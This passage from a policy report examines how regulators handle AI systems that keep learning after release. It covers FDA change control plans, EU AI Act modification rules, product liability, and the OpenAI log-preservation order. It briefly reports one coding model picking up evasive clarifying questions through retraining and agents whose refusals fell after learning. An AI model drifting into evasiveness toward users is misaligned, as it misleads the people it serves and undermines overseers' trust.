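In another FDA example, software monitors patients' heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen levels and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to reduce false alarms by retraining the model on more data. Its plan allows this if the false-alarm rate falls significantly and sensitivity, the share of real emergencies that the software detects, stays within an agreed margin of the original version's.

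The FDA leaves the figures blank. Suppose the original version detects 90% of emergencies and the margin is 3 percentage points, so the manufacturer must show that sensitivity is still above 87%. The retrained version detects 1,790 of 2,000 emergencies in the test data, or 89.5%. If we treat the original 90% as exact, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is

0.895 − 1.96 × √(0.895 × 0.105 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 0.882.

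The lower end of the confidence interval is above 87%, so the new version passes if false alarms have also fallen significantly. The manufacturer then updates the label, informs users, documents the change and releases the version without a new submission. If the test had included only 200 emergencies and the new version had detected 179, sensitivity would again be 89.5%, but the lower end would be about 85.3%. The update would fail because the test was too small to rule out an unacceptable loss of sensitivity.

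In the FDA's second scenario, the manufacturer retrains the model and finds that sensitivity and false alarms have not changed, but the model can now predict that a patient will become unstable. The manufacturer wants to advertise this ability. The FDA would require a new submission, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. This requirement makes sense even though the ability could save lives, because doctors might treat a patient who still seems stable, and nobody has measured how often such a warning would be wrong.

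It is unclear from the example what would happen if the manufacturer released the retrained model without advertising its new ability. This may not matter much for this device, since the manufacturer controls what the alarm announces. But chatbot users can discover a new ability and start relying on it whether or not the developer mentions it.

### How many devices have plans, and how many learn

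Few manufacturers use these plans. Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Only 72% of the plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of modifications, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users.

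An earlier study, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found a higher share for 2024, but still only 28 of 168 devices authorised that year had plans (16.7%). The two studies probably selected devices differently, since 168 is low for one year if the three-year total was 794.

Dabek and colleagues attribute the low uptake to barriers that nobody has yet identified. The plans are also optional, as an FDA official confirmed in RAPS's *Experts*. A manufacturer that updates its model once every two years may find it easier to file an ordinary submission than to predict its changes and defend the predictions.

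There appears to be no public count of devices that learn in use. The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI-enabled devices by June 2026, but *AEGIS* describes those on the market as generally locked, so very few are probably adaptive. Even a device with a plan can be locked. One example is Fibresolve, which helps to diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how its developers retrained the model and held it to the original targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly identifies). They also checked that it performed no worse than the previous version for subgroups of patients.

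So far, the plans have mainly made it easier to replace one frozen model with another, so they offer little evidence about whether advance approval can control a system that changes continuously.

### Why the method suits narrow systems

A plan works for the intensive-care monitor because the device has one job, doctors can check whether each alarm was correct, and the manufacturer can list the improvements it wants. A general-purpose assistant may both write code and discuss a user's medication, and good performance means something different for each task. For many requests, experts would disagree about the best answer.

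Listing the changes in advance is even harder. Cursor could have written a plan that allowed it to retrain Composer on users' responses, but the plan would have described the training and not its results, which included unplanned behaviour such as Composer's evasive clarifying questions. The same problem affects agents whose weights never change, because developers cannot list every memory an agent might store.

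Testing many abilities also makes it difficult for a harmless update to pass. Suppose each test is large enough to give an unchanged model a 90% chance of passing. If the tests are independent, the model would pass all of 20 tests only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). A developer could use larger tests or tolerate a few failures, but larger tests take longer and tolerating failures might let a serious fault through.

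Good scores may also be weak evidence that a system helps people. An update to a medical device could meet every accuracy target without making patients any healthier. Few AI medical devices have been tested for their effect on patients, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, a review of devices authorised up to December 2025. Performance is relatively easy to measure in medicine, so the gap between test scores and users' welfare is likely to be wider for a general-purpose assistant.

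### The FDA's approach to generative AI

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices built on generative AI, which produces text or other content in response to open-ended requests. Such devices can change through their prompts and safety filters as well as their models, and the agency considers it impractical to test every input they might receive, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

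The paper explores an assessment modelled on the training of doctors. A device would first undergo benchmark tests of its clinical knowledge, communication and safety. The manufacturer would then have to show that it worked under realistic clinical conditions. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before authorisation and rely more on monitoring afterwards.

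The comparison with doctors is attractive because a medical licence does not list everything a doctor may learn. However, an update to a shared model can introduce a fault on the same day at every hospital that uses it, whereas a doctor's bad habit harms only that doctor's patients. If the FDA adopts this approach for devices that keep learning, it will probably need to reassess them as they change.

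Many of these devices will also depend on a model from another company, which may update it without the manufacturer's agreement, so the manufacturer cannot list those changes in advance. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that monitoring may therefore have to cover the underlying model too. The FDA has suggested it might let model developers submit a confidential file about their model. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that this would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that each device manufacturer would still have to prove that its own product was safe.

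These are ideas for discussion, not policy, and comments closed on 19 October 2026. In September, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, so there is no practical experience yet.

### The case for extending advance approval

*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) calls change control plans the "regulatory hinge" for medical agents that improve themselves, because ordinary approval assumes the product will not change. The argument also has some force outside medicine, since under such a plan a regulator reviews the process for changing the model once and the developer applies it to every version.

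Advance approval would also address a weakness in the Illinois audit law, which lets each developer decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. A regulator could review the developer's criteria for that decision before the developer used them. That would make it harder for the developer to call a risky update minor just because a launch date was approaching.

The best candidates are specialised products built on general-purpose models. A tool that checks contracts for missing clauses has a defined task, and lawyers can mark its answers. Its developer could write a plan much like the one for the intensive-care monitor and apply it to each customer's copy, provided each customer had enough contracts for a fair test.

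For a general-purpose system, it would make more sense to list the behaviours that must not get worse. A plan could allow any update that kept refusals of malware requests, honesty under pressure and a few other behaviours within fixed margins of their levels in a saved snapshot. This rule could have blocked several changes in Shao and colleagues' experiments, in which agents' refusals fell sharply after harmless learning. It would not have stopped Composer's clarifying questions unless the plan had also listed them.

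### The case against

Medical-device manufacturers write plans for future changes because doing so spares them later submissions. American developers of general-purpose models would not gain this benefit, because they generally do not need a regulator's permission to release a model. Congress would first have to require them to seek approval, which is a much larger step than copying the FDA's exemption. The proposed FRONTIER Act might provide a more modest incentive if verifiers agreed in advance which updates needed no supplementary report.

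Another objection is that advance approval leaves the developer to test its own product. The FDA reviews the methods beforehand but does not normally check each result before release, so an error in the plan could affect every later update. A medical manufacturer at least works within a regulated quality system and risks legal action if it departs from its plan. A regulator of general-purpose AI would need similar powers and staff who could recognise a weak set of tests.

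An approved plan could also mislead users into thinking that a regulator had judged the current version safe, when the regulator had only agreed to the tests that the version would have to pass. This danger is greatest for systems that can acquire abilities nobody predicted, because the plan would contain no tests for them. Independent auditors would still have to examine the running system for such abilities, and the regulator would need the power to suspend the plan if they found a dangerous one.

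## EU law on systems that continue to learn

The EU's AI Act has a rule similar to the FDA's change plans, but it applies well beyond medicine. A company may let a high-risk AI system keep learning after release without a new assessment if the company determined the permitted changes in advance. The Act also requires monitoring, logging and the correction of faults, which partly overlap with audits, update records and rollback. The new Product Liability Directive determines who pays for some of the harm that learned behaviour causes.

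High-risk systems include AI in products that need outside safety approval, such as many medical devices, and AI for certain listed purposes, such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system (or has it developed) and supplies it under its own name. Organisations that use the system in their work, called deployers, have fewer duties.

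### Which changes need a new assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, 2026).

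Learned changes are exempt if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. According to *Recital 128* on the European Commission's AI Act site, the first assessment must also have covered them. A provider cannot list everything a system will learn from its future users, so in practice it would have to set limits on how far the system's behaviour may change.

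*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an analysis by Daniel Schnurr for the Brussels think tank CERRE, interprets the exemption this way. In one example, a retailer uses AI to rank job applicants and periodically retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications. The retraining may slightly change how well the system works for different demographic groups. If the provider's documentation allowed such retraining and capped the difference between groups, the retailer could probably continue without a new assessment. If the documentation did not mention retraining, the same change might be a substantial modification. Adding a feature that analyses applicants' videos would probably be a substantial modification unless the first assessment had anticipated it.

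A provider therefore has a reason to set wide limits, and CERRE describes the scope of the first assessment as a strategic choice. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before the device goes on sale, but for most of the purposes listed in the AI Act, the provider carries out the assessment itself. The provider could allow much drift and later report truthfully that the system had stayed within its limits. National authorities could challenge those limits, but probably only after people had been using the system for some time.

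Many small updates could also add up to a large change, even if none of them counts as substantial. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office, the Commission's AI department, consider requiring a periodic reassessment of the updates' combined effect, which would be useful. Schnurr otherwise wants routine updates to stay exempt. The CERRE series received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from that exemption, though the reassessment would add to their work.

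A permitted update to one system can also cause problems in another. In a second example from CERRE, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another to warn staff if they deteriorate afterwards. The warning system uses the risk score to set how sensitive its alarms are. The risk system's provider makes an update that its plan allows, and the scores become more accurate for elderly patients. But the warning system's provider tested it with the old scores, so its alarms may now work less well. An audit of either system alone could miss this.

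It is also unclear when testing an update becomes releasing it. The Act generally exempts research before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A provider that gives some customers an experimental version of a high-risk system, as in an A/B test, may already be supplying a modified system. This could affect nearly every update at a company that learns from live users, as Cursor does, if its product were high-risk.

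The Commission plans to issue guidelines on substantial modification, according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. The guidelines could settle some of these cases by giving examples of permitted learning.

### How close the Act comes to requiring the three tools

| Duty | Closest tool | What the duty leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring after release (Article 72) | Behavioural audit | An independent auditor and a fixed frequency |
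| Periodic audits by notified bodies (Annex VII) | Independent audit | Compulsory tests of the running system |
| Automatic logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Update record | An explicit link between an experience and a learned change |
| Corrective action (Article 20) | Rollback | A duty to keep an earlier version |
| Control of feedback loops (Article 15) | None | A prescribed method |

Article 15 contains the duty most specific to systems that learn. Providers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. For example, a recruitment system might rank women too low, so that the employer hires few of them. If the system then learned from those hiring decisions, the data would appear to justify its original bias. The provider could reduce this risk by training the system only on decisions made by people who had not seen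 the ranking, or by regularly comparing results for men and women. Article 15 leaves the choice of method to the provider.

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify situations that could create a risk or lead to a substantial modification. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period.

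These logs could show when the recruitment system ranked an applicant and what information it used. The Act does not expressly require a record of which rankings the system later learned from, or how each update changed its weights or memory. A provider could therefore argue that its logs complied even if they could not be used to replay an update. The minimum retention period is also short for systems that change slowly. If a fault began in January and an annual audit found it in December, the operator might already have deleted the logs from when it began.

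The monitoring duty comes closer to a continuing behavioural audit. Under Article 72, providers must actively collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life and use it to evaluate whether the system still complies. Providers of systems that learn would struggle to do this properly without repeating at least some of the original tests. But the provider does the work itself, and Article 72 sets no frequency for it. A provider could rely mostly on complaints and usage data, which were poor at exposing problems with GPT-4o and with New York's hiring tools.

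Among the listed purposes, only biometric systems can need independent audits, and some of their providers may assess themselves instead. A notified body, which is an organisation that a government has authorised to assess products, carries out the audits. Springlex's *Annex VII Conformity based on an assessment of the quality management system* reproduces the part of the Act under which this body examines a provider's quality system and technical documentation. The body must then check periodically that the provider still applies the quality system, and may run extra tests on the AI itself. The resulting certificate lasts at most four years before a reassessment.

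AI systems in regulated products are subject to the procedures for those products. For many medical devices, these already require a notified body to audit the manufacturer at least once a year. Article 2(13) of the amended Act allows the Commission to limit some AI Act duties, including those on logging and corrective action, where product law offers at least equal protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027.

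Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that a system no longer complies must immediately bring it back into compliance, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. Restoring a snapshot could be the fastest way to bring it back into compliance, but the provider may choose another. Without a snapshot, the provider would have to take the system out of use until a corrected version was ready. Article 20 therefore gives providers a practical reason to keep snapshots but does not require them to.

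None of these duties applies yet. The amending law of July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for the listed purposes from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 (Mondaq, *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*, 2026). Most systems already on the market by the relevant date will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A system that keeps learning might lose this exemption even if nobody decides to redesign it.

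### Continuous auditing under the ETSI specification

*Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026), a technical specification from the European standards body ETSI, describes how a provider could check compliance more often by turning legal requirements into criteria that software can measure repeatedly. According to Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing*, the method collects evidence automatically from the running system and treats change as normal.

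For the recruitment system, a provider might express the duty to control bias as a minimum impact ratio, the measure New York uses to compare selection rates. Software could calculate the ratio every week, store it with the version number, and warn staff if it fell below the minimum. The provider would have a dated series of results instead of one report from before release. These checks could also help the provider meet the monitoring duty in Article 72, which sets no frequency.

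Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act* calls the specification the first to allow continuous, automatic tracking of regulatory requirements for AI. The specification deserves some of this enthusiasm, but Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, helped to develop it. The method can also measure only what somebody has turned into a criterion, so a provider that chose weak criteria could collect reassuring evidence every week.

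Following the specification also does not give a provider the legal benefit of following a harmonised standard. If a system follows a harmonised standard and the EU has published a reference to that standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. Two other standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the harmonised standards for the AI Act. Only three were available as drafts for public comment in May 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026).

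### Changes that users never hear about

A system can stay within its approved limits and still change enough to mislead the people who rely on it. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) examines cases in which the same input produces a different output after an update and users cannot tell why. Its example is software that helps doctors decide whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer the patient to a specialist centre, or wait.

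The provider retrains the software after eight months in use because hospitals have upgraded their scanners. Overall accuracy improves slightly, and the update needs no new assessment. But the software now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and its recommendation switches between treatment and transfer in more borderline cases. Doctors who have learned when to trust it may now trust it in the wrong cases. Four days later, a doctor who doesn't know about the change keeps under observation a patient who should have been transferred, and the patient deteriorates. The provider can show that the software complied with the law, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but neither can show that the doctor knew what had changed.

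Ferrario and Hatherley propose two kinds of limit. A change that crosses an outer limit triggers a rollback, a new assessment or some other serious response. A smaller change within that limit leads to a notice to users if

Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε.

Here m(t₀) is a list of measurements when the system entered use, m(tᵢ) is the same list after update i, Δ is the difference between them, and ε is the threshold for telling users. One simple choice of Δ adds up the absolute differences. Suppose sensitivity rises from 0.91 to 0.92 and the share of patients over 75 recommended for transfer rises from 0.30 to 0.38. Then

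Δ = |0.92 − 0.91| + |0.38 − 0.30| = 0.09.

With a threshold of 0.05, users would receive a notice. If the provider measured only sensitivity, Δ would be 0.01 and users would not receive one.

The notice would be short. Doctors might see a line on the screen saying that transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may have changed, with a link to more detail. Auditors would receive a fuller record. Announcing every update would be less useful, because busy staff would soon ignore the notices.

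Because the comparison is always with t₀, once a system has moved beyond the threshold, each later version may trigger another notice even if it barely differs from the one before. A doctor who joined after the third update would also have no experience of the original version. The provider could solve both problems by basing notices on the change since the last notice, while still using the original version to check for long-term drift. Ferrario and Hatherley have not tested their method with users, and they acknowledge that the right measurements and thresholds will vary between fields.

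### General-purpose models

The rules on substantial modification fit general-purpose systems badly. A chatbot that can write code, summarise documents and discuss medicine usually has no conformity assessment to compare it with, because it is not high-risk by default. CERRE warns that such a system could gradually take on a high-risk purpose through employees' everyday use. For example, personnel staff might first ask it to summarise applications and later to compare candidates. If it also learned from their choices, it could become a recruitment tool in practice without anyone having decided to build one.

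Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet them. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. Before release, a developer that has signed the code must assess these risks and explain in a report to the AI Office why they are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reason to believe this explanation no longer holds, for instance because further training or new tools have materially changed what the model can do. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model.

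The developer must also update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model has not changed. This is closer to a recurring behavioural audit than anything the Act requires of most high-risk systems, because the assessment includes tests of the model.

The code still leaves a gap for gradual learning. A developer that turned on continual learning would clearly have made a deliberate change, but it is less clear whether each later update would count as one. If no single update seemed material, a model updated every five hours could go through about 876 versions between two six-monthly reports. The developer could close much of this gap with a reporting trigger based on the total change since its last report.

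### An insurance agent who teaches a model to discriminate

Wilf-Townsend uses an imaginary case to show how learning after release could blur responsibility. A developer takes effective steps to stop its general-purpose model from discriminating by race. A software company adapts the model into an insurance tool and sells it. An insurance agent uses the tool, which learns from the agent's work and gradually begins to discriminate illegally against clients. The agent does not intend this and is much less able than the developer to notice or prevent it.

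The AI Act classes tools that assess risk or set prices for individuals as high-risk for life and health insurance, but not for car or home insurance. Suppose an insurance agent uses a tool that sets health premiums, which a software company built on another developer's general-purpose model. The software company is the tool's provider, because it developed the tool and sells it under its own name. The original developer is responsible for the general-purpose model and must give companies that build on it certain information. The agent is a deployer, who must follow the instructions, monitor the tool and report risks.

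Under Article 25, a deployer that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider, which could change the agent's position. To see whether that has happened, suppose the tool quoted clients from an ethnic minority 1% more than other clients with the same health during the first assessment. The software company's documentation allows learning to widen this gap to at most 3%. Each week's learning adds 0.2 percentage points, so the gap passes the limit in week 11 and reaches 9% after 40 weeks.

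For the first ten weeks, the changes stay within the limit and are not a substantial modification. After that, they go beyond what the company planned and probably affect compliance with the requirements on bias, so it is hard to avoid calling the combined change a substantial modification. If the company had limited only the weekly change, for example to 0.5 points, no single update would have exceeded the limit. Schnurr's periodic reassessment should catch this kind of case.

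Article 25 does not say who "makes" a modification that results from ordinary use. The insurance agent supplied the examples, but the software company decided that the tool should learn from them and could have stopped it, so it seems more reasonable to treat the company as having made the change. If the agent were treated as having made it, the agent would have to carry out a conformity assessment of an AI model, possibly without knowing that the model had changed. The company might not know either, because CERRE finds no direct duty on someone who modifies a system to tell the original provider.

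The agent's position would be weaker if the agent had uploaded old client files and retrained the tool against the instructions. A regulator could more fairly treat the agent as the new provider, because that change would be deliberate. The software company would then generally have to give the agent the information and technical access needed for a new assessment. No court has yet ruled on either situation, because the duties do not apply until December 2027.

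The software company could prevent most of this confusion by stating what the tool may learn from each customer, measuring the gap every week, and stopping the learning automatically before the gap reached 3%. To measure the gap, it might need sensitive data about clients' ethnicity, which would raise questions under data-protection law.

Under the national laws that implement the EU's 2000 directive on racial equality, a client could claim compensation from the business that offered the discriminatory price, usually the insurer or the agent, whether or not that business is the provider. The client would not have to prove intent to discriminate. The insurer or agent could then try to recover the money from the software company, but success would depend on their contract and on national law.

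The European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability in 2025, and national law still governs most questions of liability, according to Micallef Grimaud (2026) in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*. The new Product Liability Directive is the main exception, but it would rarely help these clients. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. Under its recitals, discrimination and purely financial loss do not by themselves create liability.

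### When a manufacturer must pay for what its product learned

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, gives more help to people physically injured by a learning system. For example, an app that advises people with diabetes on their insulin doses, and learns from their records, might begin to recommend too much insulin after ten months and put a user in hospital. The user would have to prove that the app was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless.

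Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after release. A recital adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. For example, the manufacturer of an app that gives dangerous advice could not escape liability merely by showing that it had never programmed that advice.

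It would also struggle to argue that the app was safe when sold. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose later. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that this defence fails if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, including updates, or from a lack of necessary safety updates. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) states that control lasts for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates itself or through someone else. A company that hosts a learning system, or can update it remotely, will therefore usually remain responsible for what the system learns.

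The directive ties liability to the manufacturer's continuing power to change the product, and everyday use doesn't take that power away. This answers part of Wilf-Townsend's concern that learning gives more control to users who know little about AI. If another company substantially modifies the product outside the manufacturer's control and sells it again, that company also counts as a manufacturer. Mondaq's *Who's Liable Now?* notes that such a modification can be a software update or a reconfiguration.

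Models that people download and train on their own computers are harder to fit into these rules. The original developer may be unable to update those copies, and the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A person injured by a model they trained at home might have nobody to sue.

Businesses also gain little, because only natural persons can claim under the directive. If a company lost its customer database because a coding assistant had learned to write insecure code, it would have to rely on its contract or other national law. A private user who lost family photographs might have a claim, since the directive covers the loss of data not used professionally.

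The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A substantial modification after that date may bring an older product under the new rules, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. The directive's recitals count a product as newly supplied at the time it is substantially modified, whether by an update or by continuous learning. If an insulin app sold in November 2026 later learned to give dangerous advice, the date of that change could therefore help decide which law applied.

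Some national laws may not be ready. In June 2026 only Hungary had adopted the necessary legislation, and in early December Matheson reported that Ireland had not yet published a draft. Until a country adopts its own law, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive directly against a private company.

### Why manufacturers benefit from keeping records

Someone injured by the insulin app would know what dose it recommended but not what it had learned. *Defective By Design* (Cutajar, 2026) explains that the directive lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if the claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets by restricting access to documents or allowing redactions. It can also require the manufacturer to present technical evidence, such as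 a list of changes to a billion weights, in an understandable form.

Courts must presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctions in normal use. The directive's recitals mention products that lack the means to log information as the law requires. Once the AI Act's logging duty applies, a manufacturer that ignores it could therefore find it harder to defend a compensation claim, as well as facing action from a regulator.

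Courts can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but would face excessive difficulty in proving them, especially because of technical complexity. This rule seems well suited to claims about learned behaviour, because even a complete log cannot prove causation by itself. Evidence that the app often recommended too much insulin to similar patients might be enough, and the claimant would not need to identify the experience from which it learned to do so.

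The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, and good records would make that much easier. If it had saved a snapshot of the user's copy of the app from the day of the injury, it could enter the user's blood-sugar readings into it 100 times and check the recommended doses. If every dose was safe, this would be strong evidence that the user had taken a different dose or that something else had caused the injury. Without the snapshot, the manufacturer could test only the current version, which might have changed.

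Records can also help the claimant if the snapshot outputs a dangerous dose or the log contains a failed safety test. A lawyer might therefore advise a company to keep as few records as possible. This advice makes less sense under strict liability than under fault-based rules, because a company gains nothing by hiding its carelessness if the claimant doesn't have to prove it. But evidence of a defect still matters, so companies still have some reason to keep few records.

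The disclosure rule also has a weakness, because a company can disclose only the records it still has. If it routinely deleted its logs after six months and the claim arrived two years later, it could argue that it had withheld nothing. The court might still presume a defect because of the difficulty of proof, and the company would then have little evidence to respond with. Manufacturers therefore have some incentive to keep records, but not a complete one.

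Six months is much shorter than the time people have to claim. They usually have three years after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, up to a limit of ten years from when the product was supplied, or 25 years for some injuries that are slow to appear. Matheson advises companies to review how long they keep evidence about safety and decisions. For a system that learns, it makes sense to keep at least update records, test results and enough snapshots to reconstruct the version each user had at the time of an injury.

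## Legal duties to keep and to delete snapshots and records

Liability law gives companies a reason to keep snapshots and logs for years, while privacy law can require them to delete the same material. In 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that its users had deleted. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered other companies to destroy models built from people's photographs. No case on either side has yet involved a system that learns after release. Such a system would make the conflict worse, because traces of a conversation can remain in its weights after the company has erased the text.

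### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training models on its articles, and alleged that ChatGPT reproduces them for users. The newspaper and several other publishers wanted to search ChatGPT's logs for examples. OpenAI kept tens of billions of conversations, but it erased those that users had deleted, normally within 30 days. The publishers suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall would be especially likely to delete their conversations.

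In January 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the conversations that users wanted deleted. By May, the company had not said whether it would do so without a court order. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May therefore required OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required deletion. Three days later, Wang declined to reconsider.

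The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as software that other companies had built on OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, or business customers whose contracts stop OpenAI from storing their data. OpenAI put the preserved material in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could access.

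In June, OpenAI (2025) asked the district judge, Sidney Stein, to set the order aside. It had promised users control over conversations that might concern an illness, a family budget or a trade secret. It argued that the publishers could answer their question from a sample of the conversations it already held, and that nobody had shown that the deleted ones differed. It said the publishers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data was irrelevant, and that full compliance would take months of engineering.

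That percentage is weaker evidence than it seems, because the remaining 0.006% of ten billion conversations would be 600,000. The argument about sampling is stronger, but it holds only if deleted conversations resemble the others. Wang asked for a way to test this, and OpenAI later searched some of the data marked for deletion, but the result is redacted in the public version of the publishers' filing.

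Stein upheld the order on 26 June. He considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete conversations because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025).

The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to keep new data on 26 September, after four and a half months. OpenAI must still store the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. European privacy law is the likely reason for this exception, though the agreement does not give one. OpenAI also agreed to keep future logs from accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains that the publishers had named. If the court had begun with a list like this,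 it would have preserved less evidence but affected far fewer people.

### What happened to the evidence

The publishers asked for 120 million conversations and provisionally accepted 20 million, with identifying details removed. OpenAI then wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only part of it. Stein rejected this in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). By then OpenAI had delivered a first version with about 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation. Wang called it unusable, and OpenAI supplied a less redacted version later that month. In March she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports.

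The publishers, filing as News Plaintiffs (2026), asked the court in July to punish OpenAI for continuing to delete logs after the May 2025 order. They allege that OpenAI had to replace over a million conversations in the sample, about 5%, because it had deleted the originals while the order was in force. They also accuse it of compressing tens of billions of logs so that nobody could search them. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI denies violating the order. No ruling on sanctions has been reported. The main question, whether training on the articles was lawful, was also still undecided in November, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026).

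Whoever is right, the dispute shows that an update log may satisfy a duty to keep data and still be useless, because nobody can search it or because deletions have changed the sample that investigators planned to examine. A law requiring operators to keep such logs would need to specify how quickly they must be able to retrieve them.

The order covered only logs. If ChatGPT had also been updating its weights every five hours, as Cursor's Composer does at its fastest, it could have gone through 144 versions in the 30 days OpenAI allows itself to erase a deleted conversation. Each version might have learned something from that conversation, and erasing the log would not have changed any of them.

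### FTC orders to destroy models

The FTC has dealt with this problem by ordering companies to destroy the models along with the data. Its first well-known order about facial recognition models was against Everalbum, which made a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged in 2021 that Everalbum had switched on facial recognition by default for most users, used their photos to develop its own facial recognition technology, and kept photos after users deactivated their accounts. Under the settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos and any facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos or videos.

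In 2023 the FTC reached a similar settlement with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The complaint was as much about careless use of the system as about how Rite Aid had obtained the data. The FTC said that the system had produced thousands of false matches and that Rite Aid had not taken reasonable steps to prevent harm to customers. The order barred the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. It also required Rite Aid to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same.

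Ordering a company to delete a model removes the benefit of breaking the law. If the company could keep the model, it might treat a fine as the price of the data. Deletion also avoids the difficult task of working out how much each photo contributed to the model.

For a system that learns continually, such an order could be extremely expensive. Suppose improperly obtained data first enters training at version 301 of 1,750. Every later version descends from that one, so the company would have to destroy 1,450 versions, including the one in use. It could keep the first 300 if it had saved them and could prove they weren't trained on the data. A company without snapshots or an update record might have to start again from its original model.

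Destroying a model also removes evidence. If a store wrongly accused someone of theft, that person might need the old model to show how often it made mistakes. Before requiring a company to destroy a model, a regulator could let an independent auditor test it and keep the results. If a court had ordered the company to preserve the same model for a lawsuit, the company would need either the court or the regulator to change its order.

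### When weights count as personal data

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a person the right to have a company erase their personal data in certain circumstances, such as when the company no longer needs the data or when the person withdraws the consent on which it relied. This right plainly covers stored conversations, but it covers a model's weights only if they contain personal data.

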